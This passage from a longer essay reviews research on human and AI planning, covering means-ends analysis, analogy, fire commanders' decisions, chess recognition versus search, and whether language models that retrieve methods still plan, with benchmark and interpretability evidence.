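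John Sweller argues in *Cognitive Load During Problem Solving* (1988) that schemas are the main thing that distinguishes experts from novices, and that means-ends analysis is a poor way to acquire them because it leaves little mental capacity for learning. Paas and Van Merriënboer (1994) likewise call it a weak method, in which novices are so busy looking for differences and ways to reduce them that they can't attend to the features of the problem they should be learning. Experiments by Sweller and his colleagues, which VanLehn reviews, fit this account. People who used means-ends analysis rarely noticed a pattern in their own moves, such as two moves that alternated, but noticed more when the experimenters discouraged the method.

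Experts who use schemas instead of means-ends analysis can still reason about means and ends. Sweller contrasts schemas with one search technique, in which a person builds up a method by reducing one difference after another. The physicist who chose the conservation of energy reasoned about means without that technique. She had a goal, remembered a method that achieves goals of that type, and checked that it would work in this case.

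Some psychologists use the term "means-ends" more broadly. Anderson's *Problem Solving and Learning* (1993) treats Newell and Simon's analysis of means-ends problem solving as a general description of how human thought is organised. In this sense, an expert who uses a schema is still solving problems by means-ends reasoning.

Experts also have to search when no single schema clearly fits. VanLehn describes a study in which Larkin gave five physicists a short but difficult problem. Two chose the right schema at once. The other three each started with at least one wrong schema. They usually ran into a contradiction, such as forces that should have balanced but did not, and then tried another.

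Even so, people sometimes use schemas with very little reasoning. In one experiment, Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out water with three jugs. With jugs that held 21, 127 and 3 units, for example, they could get 100 units by filling the second jug, then pouring off enough to fill the first once and the third twice. After several problems with the same solution, they had to get 20 units using jugs of 23, 49 and 3. The familiar method still worked, since 49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20, but many people missed a much easier one, which was to fill the first jug and pour off 3 units.

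These people still had good reason to expect their method to work, and could check it by simple arithmetic. They are like the traveller who repaired her train plan and overlooked her neighbour's free lift. Their behaviour shows that people who reuse a plan may stop looking for better ones, but it doesn't show that they aren't reasoning.

### The fortress and the tumour

To plan by adapting an old case, people first have to recall the right one. Gick and Holyoak (1980), in *Analogical Problem Solving*, tested this recall with a medical problem from the psychologist Karl Duncker. A doctor wants to destroy a stomach tumour with rays. Rays strong enough to destroy it would also destroy the healthy tissue on the way, while weaker rays would harm neither. One solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions, so that they are strong only where they meet.

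Before working on the problem, participants read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. Many roads lead to it, but mines on the roads would go off under a large force. So he splits his army into small groups, which approach along different roads and arrive at the same time.

In the results Pedone (2001) reviews, about 10 percent of people thought of the converging rays without having read a story, and about 30 percent did after reading one. About another 50 percent found the solution when the experimenters told them to use the story. Bauernschmidt repeated the comparison in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory* and again found that people did significantly better when told to use the story.

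Most of those who failed at first still remembered the story. In one experiment they had memorised it along with two others, and could use it once they had the hint. It had not occurred to them that a story about soldiers might help with a tumour. People are more likely to notice the connection after reading two stories with the same solution, though a delay of a few minutes and a change of setting can remove this benefit.

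People do better with examples from the same subject as the problem. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) note that beginners in statistics and programming often use one example as a guide to another, whereas unprompted transfer between subjects that look different is much rarer. This may be partly because students expect earlier examples to help. VanLehn mentions physics students who page back through a chapter to find a worked example like their exercise. But superficial similarity can mislead. In experiments by Brian Ross, people learning probability often chose a method because its example had a similar story, even when the method was wrong.

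The fortress experiments count against the idea that people can rely on remembering a useful case whenever they know one. They do not show that people seldom reuse plans in everyday life. The traveller's next trip to the airport looks very much like her last one, so she should have no trouble remembering it. Someone who fails to recall the fortress may also still come up with a plan. People who had read no story suggested other treatments to Duncker, such as making the healthy tissue less sensitive to the rays. They had seen that the obvious plan would harm the healthy tissue, and looked for a way to prevent that.

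Using the story after the hint also takes some thought. A general can divide an army by giving orders, but a doctor who wants several weak rays may need several machines. The mines threaten the army itself, whereas the rays threaten the tissue around the tumour. People also have to realise for themselves that there are many ways to reach the tumour, because the description of the medical problem leaves this out.

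One of Gick and Holyoak's experiments suggests that participants did not usually swap "soldiers" for "rays" without understanding why the plan would work, though some might have. The researchers changed the military story so that the general had quite a different problem, although his solution still matched a good treatment for the tumour. Fewer participants transferred the solution, so they seem to have paid attention to what it was for. If they were only copying it, the change should have made little difference.

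### Checking a remembered option

Recalling a useful case, working out how to apply it and checking that it will work are separate abilities. The fortress experiments mainly concern the first two. Research on fire commanders is more informative about checking. Leake cites Gary Klein and Roberta Calderwood's studies of decisions under time pressure as evidence that people reason from cases.

In the mid-1980s Klein and his colleagues interviewed 26 experienced commanders about 156 decisions they had made during fires and rescues. In about 80 percent of these, the commander recognised a familiar type of situation and knew the usual response. There were signs that he had compared several options side by side in fewer than 12 percent.

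If a commander had time and some doubt about the usual response, he would imagine carrying it out. If he foresaw a problem, he tried to fix it, and if he couldn't, he went on to the next option. In one case, a rescue team had to get a barely conscious woman off the metal supports of a road sign below a bridge. The team's leader imagined putting a rescue harness on her and saw that it would not work. He rejected a second device for similar reasons. Then he thought of the belt that firefighters wear on ladders, imagined each step of fastening it and lowering her, found no problem and gave the order.

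The leader remembered what each device was for, but he had to figure out whether it would work for a woman in that position. This is the same use of simulation as in the version of CHEF that runs its simulator before cooking, and it meets the derivation condition. He took the first option that seemed good enough, whereas Aristotle's doctor looks for the easiest and best means. But the four conditions don't require an agent to compare means.

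Commanders do not always do this. If a fire is familiar and time is short, they may act at once, as the passenger who remembered the taxi did. Even then, because they recognise the type of fire, they have expectations, for example about how quickly water should bring down the flames, and they reconsider if those expectations are not met.

Checking also seems to improve with experience. VanLehn describes a study by Alan Schoenfeld in which people thought aloud while working on unusual mathematics problems. The experts commented about once a minute on their progress or on whether an approach was likely to work. The novices often chose an approach with little assessment and followed it for ten or twenty minutes.

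The three abilities matter in different ways to whether people reason about means. Someone who doesn't think of the fortress story has missed a chance to reason from it, but may reason well from something else. Someone who can apply the story once another person points it out has shown that she can adapt a solution to a new goal. Someone who remembers a plan easily but never checks it may do no reasoning at all, even if the plan usually works. Schank comes close to accepting this last point when he lists, among the things people need to decide better, the ability to reject a remembered plan on some sound basis.

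### What people cannot report

Much of this evidence comes from what people say about their own thinking. VanLehn warns that even articulate people often fall silent just when they are choosing what to do. When experts do speak at that point, as chess players did in one study, they often say the choice was obvious. An expert who says nothing may only have recognised a pattern, or she may have ruled out alternatives too quickly to notice.

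People interviewed after the event may also give reasons that they did not have at the time. Schank stresses this himself, and he thinks the friend with the boat made up practical arguments for a preference that began in childhood. The rescue leader might similarly have put together part of his account of the harness during the interview. Klein's team also asked about unusual incidents, so commanders may imagine an option before using it less often than the interviews suggest.

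Experiments that change the task depend less on what people can report. Gick and Holyoak could see the effect of a hint without asking anyone how they had thought of the rays, and Chi and colleagues could write new problems to separate the effect of the physical laws involved from that of the objects described. Researchers could similarly show fire commanders a simulated fire that looks routine except for one detail that would make the usual response fail. A commander who starts to give the usual order and then stops has noticed that it would fail, even if he later says he just knew.

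## How much expert planning is recognition and how much is search

A fire commander who gives the right order within seconds may have recognised the type of fire or quickly imagined the next few minutes. It is hard for researchers to tell which from an interview. Board games make it easier, because a researcher can show a player an unfamiliar position, limit her thinking time, and compare her move with a strong computer's choice. *Recognition* here means that the position brings a move or a judgement to mind without search.

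### What chess masters remember

In the 1940s the psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked five grandmasters and five strong players below that level to think aloud while choosing a move. According to *Expertise in Chess* (Gobet and Charness, 2006), the grandmasters looked no further ahead than the others and considered about as many moves. But they chose better moves, decided faster, and spent their time on more relevant lines of play.

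De Groot found a much clearer difference in memory. After seeing a position for about five seconds, masters and grandmasters could put 23 or 24 of its 25 pieces back on the right squares.

In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) repeated this test with a master, a good amateur and a beginner. In positions from the middle of real games, with 24 to 26 pieces on the board, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly after one look, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon scrambled the pieces, all three players did worse than the beginner had done on the real positions, and the master had no advantage. So the master remembered real positions well because they contained arrangements he knew, not simply because he had a better memory.

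Chase and Simon called these familiar arrangements *chunks*. They identified the chunks by timing the players, assuming that a pause of more than two seconds between pieces marked the start of a new one. If short-term memory holds about five chunks, and a master's chunks contain four or five pieces each, a master can remember 20 or more pieces.

In chunking theory, recognizing a chunk, or familiar pattern of pieces, gives a chess player access to a move, a plan or a judgement of who is better placed. This would explain how grandmasters find good moves without searching more than other players. Early estimates put the number of patterns a master needs at between 10,000 and 100,000, and later computer simulations suggest that a grandmaster needs at least 300,000.

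A chunk with a move attached is much like an entry in the General Problem Solver's table, which gives an operator to try. It isn't a stored plan for the whole game. Chase and Simon's master recognised which games four of nine further positions came from, but he remembered these only slightly better than the rest (83 percent of the pieces compared with 79). He seems to have relied on smaller patterns that occur in many games.

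The memory experiments do not show that recognizing these patterns brings moves to mind, since the players only had to put pieces back. Later studies weakened the claim that stronger players search no deeper than weaker ones. Dennis Holding objected that de Groot's sample was small and included no weak players. Studies with weaker players found differences in depth, and Neil Charness suggested that depth of search increases until a player is fairly strong and then levels off. But Charness also followed one Canadian player for nine years, from average strength to international master level, and found no significant increase in depth.

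### Playing with less time

In *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* (1996), Fernand Gobet and Herbert Simon concluded that recognition contributes much more than looking ahead to chess at the world champion's level. They reasoned that having little time to think should make experts play much worse if they mainly search for good moves, but only slightly worse if they mainly recognise them. They examined matches that the world champion Garry Kasparov played against several strong opponents at once. Kasparov had far less time per move than in a tournament, but his results were only slightly worse.

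Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst objected that Gobet and Simon had not reported how much Kasparov's results varied. Gobet gives the figures in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* (2003). On the Elo scale, which rates players by their results, masters start at about 2200 and grandmasters at about 2500. Kasparov's median performance in these matches was 2682, and the middle half of his results spanned about 200 points.

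Chabris and Hearst also collected games between top grandmasters at different speeds. They used a computer to count blunders, which they defined as moves at least a pawn and a half worse than the best one.

| Type of game | Time per move | Blunders per 1,000 moves |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | about 3 minutes | 5.02 |
| Rapid | under 30 seconds | 6.85 |
| Blindfold (players cannot see the board) | about the same as rapid | 7.63 |

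Chabris and Hearst considered the difference in blunders between classical and rapid games substantial, and took it as evidence that search matters more than Gobet and Simon had claimed. Gobet draws the opposite conclusion from the same figures. In rapid games, the players had less than a sixth of the time but made only 36.5 percent more blunders, or about two more in every thousand moves. He argues that the play of people who depended mainly on search would have worsened more.

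How much depth a player loses when she has less time depends on how she searches. Suppose she considers four moves at every turn and follows all of them. Looking one turn further then takes about four times as long, so with a sixth of the time she loses only about 1.3 turns of depth. If she follows a single line of play instead, she can look only a sixth as far. A small loss of quality therefore does not show that she was hardly searching. Gobet also concedes that counting blunders picks up only gross mistakes, and that top players lose more games through an accumulation of small errors, so blunder counts may underestimate the loss of quality.

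Another way to limit search is to give players a second task. Holding had them count backwards while choosing a move, which he expected to disrupt search but not recognition. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on planning, reports that counting backwards affected experts more than novices, as did time pressure in a similar experiment. Both results would be expected if experts owe part of their advantage to search. The review does not give the size of either effect.

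A larger study of time pressure suggests the opposite. Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, in *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess* (2025), compared thousands of players who had reached the same two positions in games with different time limits. In one position, a computer chose the same move whether it looked one turn ahead or fifteen, and having more time did not help people. In the other, the deeper search found a move that raised the chance of winning by about 15 percentage points. People with more time found better moves in this position, but the weaker players improved most, while the stronger ones already chose well in the fastest games.

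The stronger players may have recognised the right move or searched faster. Two positions are also too few to overturn the earlier results. Limiting players' time shows that extra thinking helps in some positions, but it does not cleanly separate recognition from search.

### Four in a row

Chess is so complicated that researchers have struggled to build models that predict an individual player's moves. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, used a simpler game. Two players take turns placing pieces on a four-by-nine board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game still has about 12 million billion possible unfinished positions, so nobody can search them all.

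Their model of a player gives each position a quick score by counting useful patterns, such as three pieces in a line, and weighting each kind. It then improves these scores by looking ahead. For example:

1. Black has two promising moves, with scores of 2.3 and 1.8. The model looks first at what could follow the better one.
2. White has three plausible replies. White will choose the reply that is worst for black, and that one leaves black with a score of 0.3.
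3. The first move is now worth only 0.3, so the model turns to the other move and looks at the replies to that.

The model also ignores lines of play that look bad, adds some random error to its scores, and overlooks some patterns, as people do.

Nobody can directly observe how far a player looks ahead, so the researchers adjusted the model's settings for each player to best predict their moves. They used the length of the best line of play in the model's search as the player's planning depth. The model correctly predicted 41 percent of moves they had not used to adjust it, far more than random guessing would. It also predicted, less exactly, how long people thought and where on the board they looked. Versions without search predicted moves less well.

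Thirty people then played in five sessions. Their estimated planning depth grew by about a quarter of a move per session, although they played faster. Their Elo ratings rose by 90 points, and the researchers attributed 36 of these to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns. Among 1,000 users of a mobile app, depth grew by a little under one move over 100 games.

The finding that experienced players search deeper is more certain than the estimates of how deep they search. The model put most people's depth at four to six moves, more than they reported themselves, partly because it often keeps searching after it has settled on a move. When van Opheusden and colleagues added a rule for stopping earlier, the estimates fell but were still higher for experienced players.

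In another experiment, people searched deeper when they had 20 seconds per move than when they had five, but they played no better. Judging by the model, they also overlooked more patterns, which cancelled out the benefit of the deeper search.

Practice also improved recognition. Experienced players were better at remembering specifically the patterns that the model uses to score positions. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that recognising these patterns quickly lets a player assess more positions in the same time, and so look further ahead. Gobet, who had long argued for the importance of recognition, accepts the finding about depth in his commentary with Waters, *Searching for answers* (2023).

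His own theory also combines the two. A computer model of chess that he built in the 1990s recognises patterns both in the position on the board and in the positions it reaches by looking ahead. With enough patterns to approximate a grandmaster, it gets 85 percent of the moves it considers from memory and 15 percent from general rules of thumb. A person who searched like this would retrieve nearly all the moves she considered, but she would still work out where they led. She would meet the derivation condition for means-end reasoning whenever she chose a move because of what she had worked out.

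### Games without experience

A player who has never seen a game has few patterns to recognise. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2026) invented variations on noughts and crosses with different boards and rules for winning. In one of their 121 games, a player who gets three in a row loses. Almost all the games were new to the participants.

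In one experiment, 238 people read the rules and judged who was likely to win, without playing. The researchers compared these judgements with the results of several models playing against themselves. The model that matched best looks only one step ahead and evaluates whether a move would help it to win or hinder its opponent. About six simulated games with this model accounted for 81 percent of the variation in people's average judgements, compared with 65 percent for a model that searches about five moves deep, like the one for experienced four-in-a-row players. The one-step model also generally matched how people moved when they first played.

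Planning with little search therefore does not necessarily involve much retrieval. These people had no stored plans for the new games, although they probably knew similar ones. They seem to have used the rules to work out which moves would bring them closer to winning, which is means-end reasoning that looks only a very short way ahead.

### Reusing parts of a solution

Strong players have also memorized some sequences of moves, especially openings, and may simply replay them. Other experiments examine how people come to reuse sequences in tasks they have just learned.

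Quentin Huys and colleagues had people make a series of choices between two moves on a small map. Each move won or lost money, and the best route sometimes began with a large loss. People considered several routes but tended to abandon any that looked bad early. In a 2015 paper, Huys and colleagues found that people also split the task into fragments and reused earlier solutions to them. This lies between planning from scratch and replaying a stored plan, because people still had to choose which fragments to combine. Noémi Éltető and Peter Dayan have since modelled how a planner can reuse familiar sequences of actions within its search.

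People also divide up routes. *Gaze dynamics prior to navigation support hierarchical planning* reports that people choosing between two equally long paths through a maze preferred the one that crossed fewer boundaries between the maze's regions. In another study, people planned journeys on a virtual underground network by lines and stations.

Planning in larger units saves memory. *Model-based hierarchical reinforcement learning and human action control* simulates planners that tend to lose their place when they imagine a long series of steps. Those that could jump straight to an intermediate goal sometimes succeeded where planners that imagined every step failed. *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning* proposes that people might store the solution to a part they often repeat, such as getting from the bed to the bedroom door, and insert it into longer plans. STRIPS's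 macro operators use the same idea.

### Searching a few steps and remembering the rest

People can also store how well things usually turn out from a certain point, without storing what to do next. The traveller may know from experience that she nearly always catches her flight if she is at the station by 8:05. This knowledge, a *stored value*, lets her stop planning once she has worked out how to reach the station in time.

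Some models of human planning combine search with stored values in this way. A person imagines the first *k* steps of a plan and uses memory for everything after that. In its simplest form, her estimate of the plan's value is

*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₖ + *V*(*s*ₖ),

where *r*₁ to *r*ₖ are the gains or losses she expects from the steps she imagines, *s*ₖ is the state she would then be in, and *V*(*s*ₖ) is the stored value of that state. If *k* is zero, she relies entirely on memory. The larger *k* is, the more she searches.

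Time pressure reduces *k* in these models. Practice makes stored values more reliable, so a person gradually has less reason to search. *Optimizing the depth and the direction of prospective planning using information values* adds a way to decide where to search. The model searches further along a line of action only if doing so is likely to improve its choice enough to be worth the time. Kuperwajs and colleagues' 2026 review reports that this approach reproduces several patterns in people's behaviour, including the effect of time pressure on search depth.

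A stored value, like a stored plan, can be out of date. On the morning of the strike, being at the station by 8:05 is worth much less than usual. The traveller will notice this if she imagines one more step, boarding the train, but not if she stops imagining at the station and relies on the value she remembers.

The best-known test for a mixture of planning and stored values is the *two-step task*. A person first chooses between two symbols, A and B. Each symbol usually leads to its own pair of options, but occasionally leads to the other's pair. She then picks one of the options and may win money. Suppose she chooses A, happens to get the pair that usually follows B, and wins. If she only repeats choices that won money, she will choose A again. If she plans, she will choose B, because it is more likely to lead back to the winning option.

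In the original experiment, people's choices fitted a mixture of planning and repeating actions that had been rewarded. But the review describes how a sophisticated learner can make choices that look planned without planning, and how someone who plans with a mistaken idea of the task can seem only to repeat rewarded actions. So even in a task designed to separate the two, researchers cannot be sure of the proportions.

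### Proportions that change with the task

People adjust how far ahead they plan to suit the problem. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* reports an experiment with puzzles that required players to plan between one and eight steps ahead to collect a set of gems. At each required depth, the model that planned exactly that many steps ahead best matched people's first attempts. An average search depth would therefore depend heavily on which puzzles the researchers chose.

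The balance may also change as people improve. One proposal in the 2026 review is that novices become experts mainly through better search, and experts become grandmasters mainly through better recognition. Kuperwajs and colleagues state that there is still no process-level theory of how people plan in chess, meaning one that describes the steps a player takes to arrive at a move. Without such a theory, researchers can't test the proposal properly. They can show that both recognition and search contribute to a grandmaster's planning, but not how much each contributes.

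The claim that people mostly retrieve their plans is therefore not established for planning in general. It may be true of familiar errands, which these experiments do not cover. A chess player's opponent tries to take her out of positions she knows, whereas the traveller's train usually leaves at the same time each day. Kuperwajs and colleagues list as an open question whether findings from controlled laboratory tasks hold in more natural settings.

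## Whether language models that retrieve thereby fail to plan

Nobody concludes that a grandmaster doesn't plan because most of the moves she considers come from memory. Kambhampati does draw a conclusion like this about language models. These programs learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next word, and they write a plan by predicting one word after another. His argument, from 2024, goes roughly as follows:

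1. Language models produce plans by approximate retrieval.
2. Retrieving a plan is not planning unless the system can establish that the plan is correct.
3. When his group disguised the names in planning problems, GPT-4 did far worse, which suggests that it had been retrieving plans and could not work them out.
4. So language models do not plan.

Kambhampati designed PRIAR to reuse stored plans, so he does not object to them. But he locates the reasoning in assembling what one knows into a plan without conflicts between its subgoals, and he thinks that many researchers who reported planning in language models overlooked this. Some chose tasks whose subgoals hardly affect each other. Others relied on a person to notice the conflicts and keep prompting the model until it removed them. A rough plan for a wedding can look complete to someone who never has to carry it out. He also mentions travel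 guides, mostly extracted from language models, that disappointed the people who bought them.

### What "approximate retrieval" covers

Kambhampati bases the first premise mainly on how language models learn and work. Unlike a database, which finds a record and returns it exactly, a language model reconstructs a likely continuation of its input, so it mixes material from many sources and can't be relied on to reproduce any one of them.

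On this description, a language model is unlike Block's machine, which prints stored sentences exactly. But the description doesn't explain how the model arrives at each word. A travel agent dictating an itinerary also produces it one word at a time, whether she remembers it or is working it out. If "approximate retrieval" covers all text produced this way, the first premise is true of every language model, but a model could retrieve in this sense and still work out what its plan would achieve. A stronger version of the premise, which researchers can test, is that models find plans for similar problems in their training text and change the details.

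Ruis, Mozes and Bae (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested something close to this, using simple mathematics instead of plans. They estimated which documents, in a sample of 2.5 billion words and word fragments from the training text, had most influenced two models' answers. The models relied on a mostly different set of documents for each factual question, but a document often had a similar influence on many answers to mathematical questions of the same type. The most influential documents for the mathematical questions often showed how to solve a problem with a formula or a piece of code.

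Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models' approach to reasoning is "unlike retrieval". It is certainly unlike retrieving answers, since a document that answers one question would not help with the next. It is more like retrieving a method, as the physicists did when they recognised that a problem called for the conservation of energy. A model that has learned a method still has to apply it to the numbers in the question. However, the study covered only three kinds of simple problem, and its larger model was small by today's standards.

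An experiment in *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) suggests that models can also learn procedures separately from any subject. Training models first on abstract, structured data improved the results of later training on ordinary language, code or mathematics. At least some of what a model learns is therefore more general than a collection of remembered texts.

### Choosing a word in advance

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity while it writes. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes planning from improvisation. It counts a model as planning if the model selects a later word in advance and chooses the words in between to lead up to it.

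The first example is a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Earlier research found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by Anthropic, internally represented the words "rabbit" and "habit" before it started the second line. The line normally ended with "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed the internal activity for that word, the model wrote a line ending with "habit".

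Nainani and colleagues turned this into two tests. First, something in the model's internal activity must represent a later word. Second, suppressing that activity early must change the next word and at least one of the words in between, and must stop the later word from appearing. They applied the tests to Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. It completed the couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but nothing in its activity passed both tests. The activity for "habit" mattered only when the model reached the last word, so they conclude that the model improvised.

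On programming tasks, the same model sometimes planned and sometimes improvised, even within a single task. One task was to sort a list of pairs by the second item in each pair. The instruction the model wrote contains a 1 near the end, which is how Python refers to the second item. The model's activity represented this 1 several words in advance. When the researchers suppressed that representation, the model closed the bracket early and left out the reference to the second item, and the program failed.

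Planning in this sense is compatible with retrieval. Claude 3.5 Haiku probably found "rabbit" because its training had linked words that rhyme, but it still had to choose other words that would lead there. But passing the tests does not show that a model worked anything out. In another task, Gemma-2-2B had to calculate tetrahedral numbers, which count the balls in a triangular pyramid. It used the formula *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/6, and its activity represented the final 2 before it began writing the formula. The model passes both tests, but the formula is in textbooks, and a student reciting it from memory might also have the end in mind when she starts.

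### Disguising the names

Kambhampati's third premise is now out of date. His group began testing GPT-3 on planning problems in the summer of 2022. GPT-4 later produced correct plans for about 30 percent of block-stacking problems. The group concluded in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) that language models could not plan by themselves even in a simple, familiar setting.

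To find out whether GPT-4 had retrieved the plans that did work, the group replaced the names of the actions and objects. For example, "put block A on block B" might become "zib K on M", with the same preconditions and effects. Ordinary planning programs are unaffected by this change because they don't use the meanings of the names, but GPT-4's performance collapsed.

Other models planned badly for some time afterwards. *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (2025) reports that 20 models struggled to produce plans from formal descriptions of problems.

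Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gave Qwen 2.5-72B the same 40 blocks problems with different proportions of the names replaced by meaningless ones. It solved 67.5 percent with the original names, 47.5 percent with half replaced, and 40 percent with all replaced. The model never declined to answer. The additional failures came from actions that were impossible at that point or that it had written incorrectly.

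The incorrectly written actions suggest that the difficulty was partly in reading and copying strange names. A person who can plan a trip would also make more mistakes if the timetable were full of meaningless words. A fall in performance shows that familiar names help a model, but it doesn't show that the model was retrieving its plans.

Qwen 2.5-72B was also far from the best model available by then. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, tested stronger ones on 360 newly generated problems of eight kinds, taken from an international planning competition. The problems included stacking up to 477 blocks, operating a lift, and making sandwiches for children with allergies. They compared the models with programs such as Scorpion Maidu, which had won one of the competition's contests in 2023. These are the numbers of problems solved:

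| System | Original names | Disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

GPT-4.1's results resemble those that Kambhampati reported for GPT-4. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more problems than Scorpion Maidu with the original names and almost as many with disguised ones. If GPT-4's sharp drop in performance with disguised names was evidence that it retrieved plans by their familiar names, Gemini 3.1 Pro's loss of only 14 problems is evidence that it mostly did not.

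The model might still have recognised the problems in some other way. Gemini models write out some of their reasoning before answering, and Corrêa and colleagues read it. Gemini 3.1 Pro often identified the original puzzle from its structure in four of the eight kinds of problem, for example because something had to push boxes around a grid, but never in the other four. Disguising the names reduced the number of problems it solved by seven in each group of four, so recognising the puzzle does not seem to explain how well it did.

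Disguising the names only hinders retrieval that depends on names. A physicist who classifies problems by the laws involved would recognise a familiar type even if she had never heard of the objects in it. Similarly, a model that recognised a problem's structure and recalled a suitable method would do well on this test. The test therefore cannot establish whether a model starts from something it remembers, though it is more informative about what the model does next.

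### From a method to a plan

The models in this comparison can't have been replaying whole plans, because the problems were new. Simple substitution would not have been enough either, because one impossible step would have made a plan fail, and some of the correct plans had more than 200 steps. One that GPT-5 wrote for the lift had 1,729.

In the blocks problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put all the blocks on the table first and then built the required stacks. This well-known method, which the model may have learned from its training text, prevents many conflicts between subgoals, including the one in the problem with blocks A, B and C. But the method does not determine which block to move next in a particular problem. The model had to take blocks off the top of each old stack and build each new one from the bottom. In doing so, it assembled knowledge into a plan that could be carried out, which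 is the part Kambhampati calls reasoning.

The results with disguised names are even clearer in the four kinds of problem that Gemini 3.1 Pro never recognised. Because the names were meaningless, it had to rely on the descriptions of each action's preconditions and effects. It solved 134 of these 180 problems, five more than Scorpion Maidu. It could hardly have solved so many without working out what its actions would make true, which the derivation condition requires.

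The model also wrote much more reasoning when the names were disguised, and sometimes reached its limit of about 65,000 words and word fragments. This would make sense if it had to work out things it would normally have recalled from the names. However, a model's written reasoning may be as incomplete a record of what it does as a fire commander's interview is of what he thought.

With the original names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more of the sandwich problems than Scorpion Maidu (44 of 45, compared with 23) but fewer of the planetary rover problems (16, compared with 31). Corrêa and colleagues note that language models do especially well when a plan repeats the same pattern of actions. The models may be better at applying a general method than at searching among many possibilities. The lift problems do not fit this explanation very well, though. They are also repetitive, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved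 36 of them while Scorpion Maidu solved all 45.

### Who checks the plan

The second premise requires a system to establish that its plan is correct. Kambhampati had evidence that the models of the time could not do this. In two studies from his laboratory, asking a model to criticise and improve its own answers made the results worse, because the model accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones.

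Kambhampati also warns against giving a model credit for someone else's checking. The horse Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to signals people gave unintentionally. Similarly, a person who knows what a good plan looks like may keep asking a model to try again until it produces one. He recommends combining a language model with a separate program that checks its plans and returns the errors to it, much as SAGE does for its household robot.

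Corrêa and colleagues avoided this problem. They gave each model one attempt at each planning problem and no access to other programs. A separate program checked the finished plans but gave the models no feedback, so neither a person nor another program could have steered them towards a correct plan.

Gemini 3.1 Pro still failed to produce a correct plan for 115 of the 360 problems, and a user without a checker could not have been sure which plans to trust. This is a good reason to check a language model's plans, but it concerns whether a user is justified in trusting a plan. It doesn't show that the model did no reasoning when it produced the 245 correct ones.

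The strength of the second premise depends on what it means to *establish* that a plan is correct. If it means proving that the plan will work, hardly anyone plans outside mathematics and simple puzzles. The traveller can't prove that her taxi won't break down, and PRIAR's plans are guaranteed to work only if its information is right. Under Martha Pollack's definition, people can even have plans that are bound to fail.

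It is more reasonable to require only that a system check its plan against the information it has about the actions and the situation, and change the plan if it finds a fault. People often do this, and language models can too. The older studies are evidence that earlier models did it badly when asked to review their own answers. The newer results suggest that some models now do it much better, at least while constructing a plan, although Corrêa and colleagues did not measure how often the models caught their own mistakes.

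### Solutions that nobody had written down

In 2026, language models solved many problems that researchers had failed to solve for years. The models can't have done this by replaying whole solutions, because no solutions existed yet.

One of the problems concerns *minimum spanning trees*. If engineers want to connect villages by cable and know the cost of each possible cable, a minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of cables that links all the villages. Computer scientists wanted an algorithm that finds it in time proportional to the size of the network, using only comparisons between costs and making no random choices. Lecture slides from the University of Illinois' *Algorithms & Models of Computation* (2020) list a 1995 algorithm that is fast enough on average but makes random choices, and a 2000 algorithm that makes no random choices but is very slightly too slow. The slides describe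 the problem as still open.

Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song (2026), in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, present an algorithm that meets all the requirements. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that they credited the main ideas to an OpenAI model and said they had verified, simplified and clarified them. The model could not have found this algorithm in its training text, but it could have started from the earlier algorithms, which researchers had been publishing and teaching for decades.

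Another result from 2026 gives an example of such an adaptation. An OpenAI model proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which says that a certain kind of problem is hard to solve even approximately. Aaronson (2026), in *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, describes the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz's lectures on the proof. Researchers already knew how a proof might be structured, but one component required a suitable *code*, a systematic way of representing information, and their attempts with two known codes had stalled. The model found a new code that avoids the limitations of both. Moshkovitz calls it "Hadamard with a noise test", after one of the two earlier codes.

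The finished proof looks like a repair, because it keeps an existing structure and replaces the part that did not work with another that serves the same purpose. The proof doesn't show how the model found the new code. The model may have tried many possibilities and rejected nearly all of them, but that would have required a way to check which ones worked, and proposing solutions and testing them against a goal is a form of search.

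OpenAI also released a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. If the model also wrote this version, it established from first principles that its idea was correct, as Kambhampati asks, since the computer only checked the argument.

These results, from some of the strongest models using a lot of computing power, do not show that a language model reasons the same way when someone asks it for a packing list. It may well put the list together from the many packing lists in its training text, much as a person might from memory.

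### "People retrieve too"

One reply to Kambhampati is that people also retrieve their plans, so language models should be judged the same way. This is partly right, because people often start from something they remember and still reason about means, so a system can both retrieve and plan. Kambhampati could accept this, since PRIAR does both.

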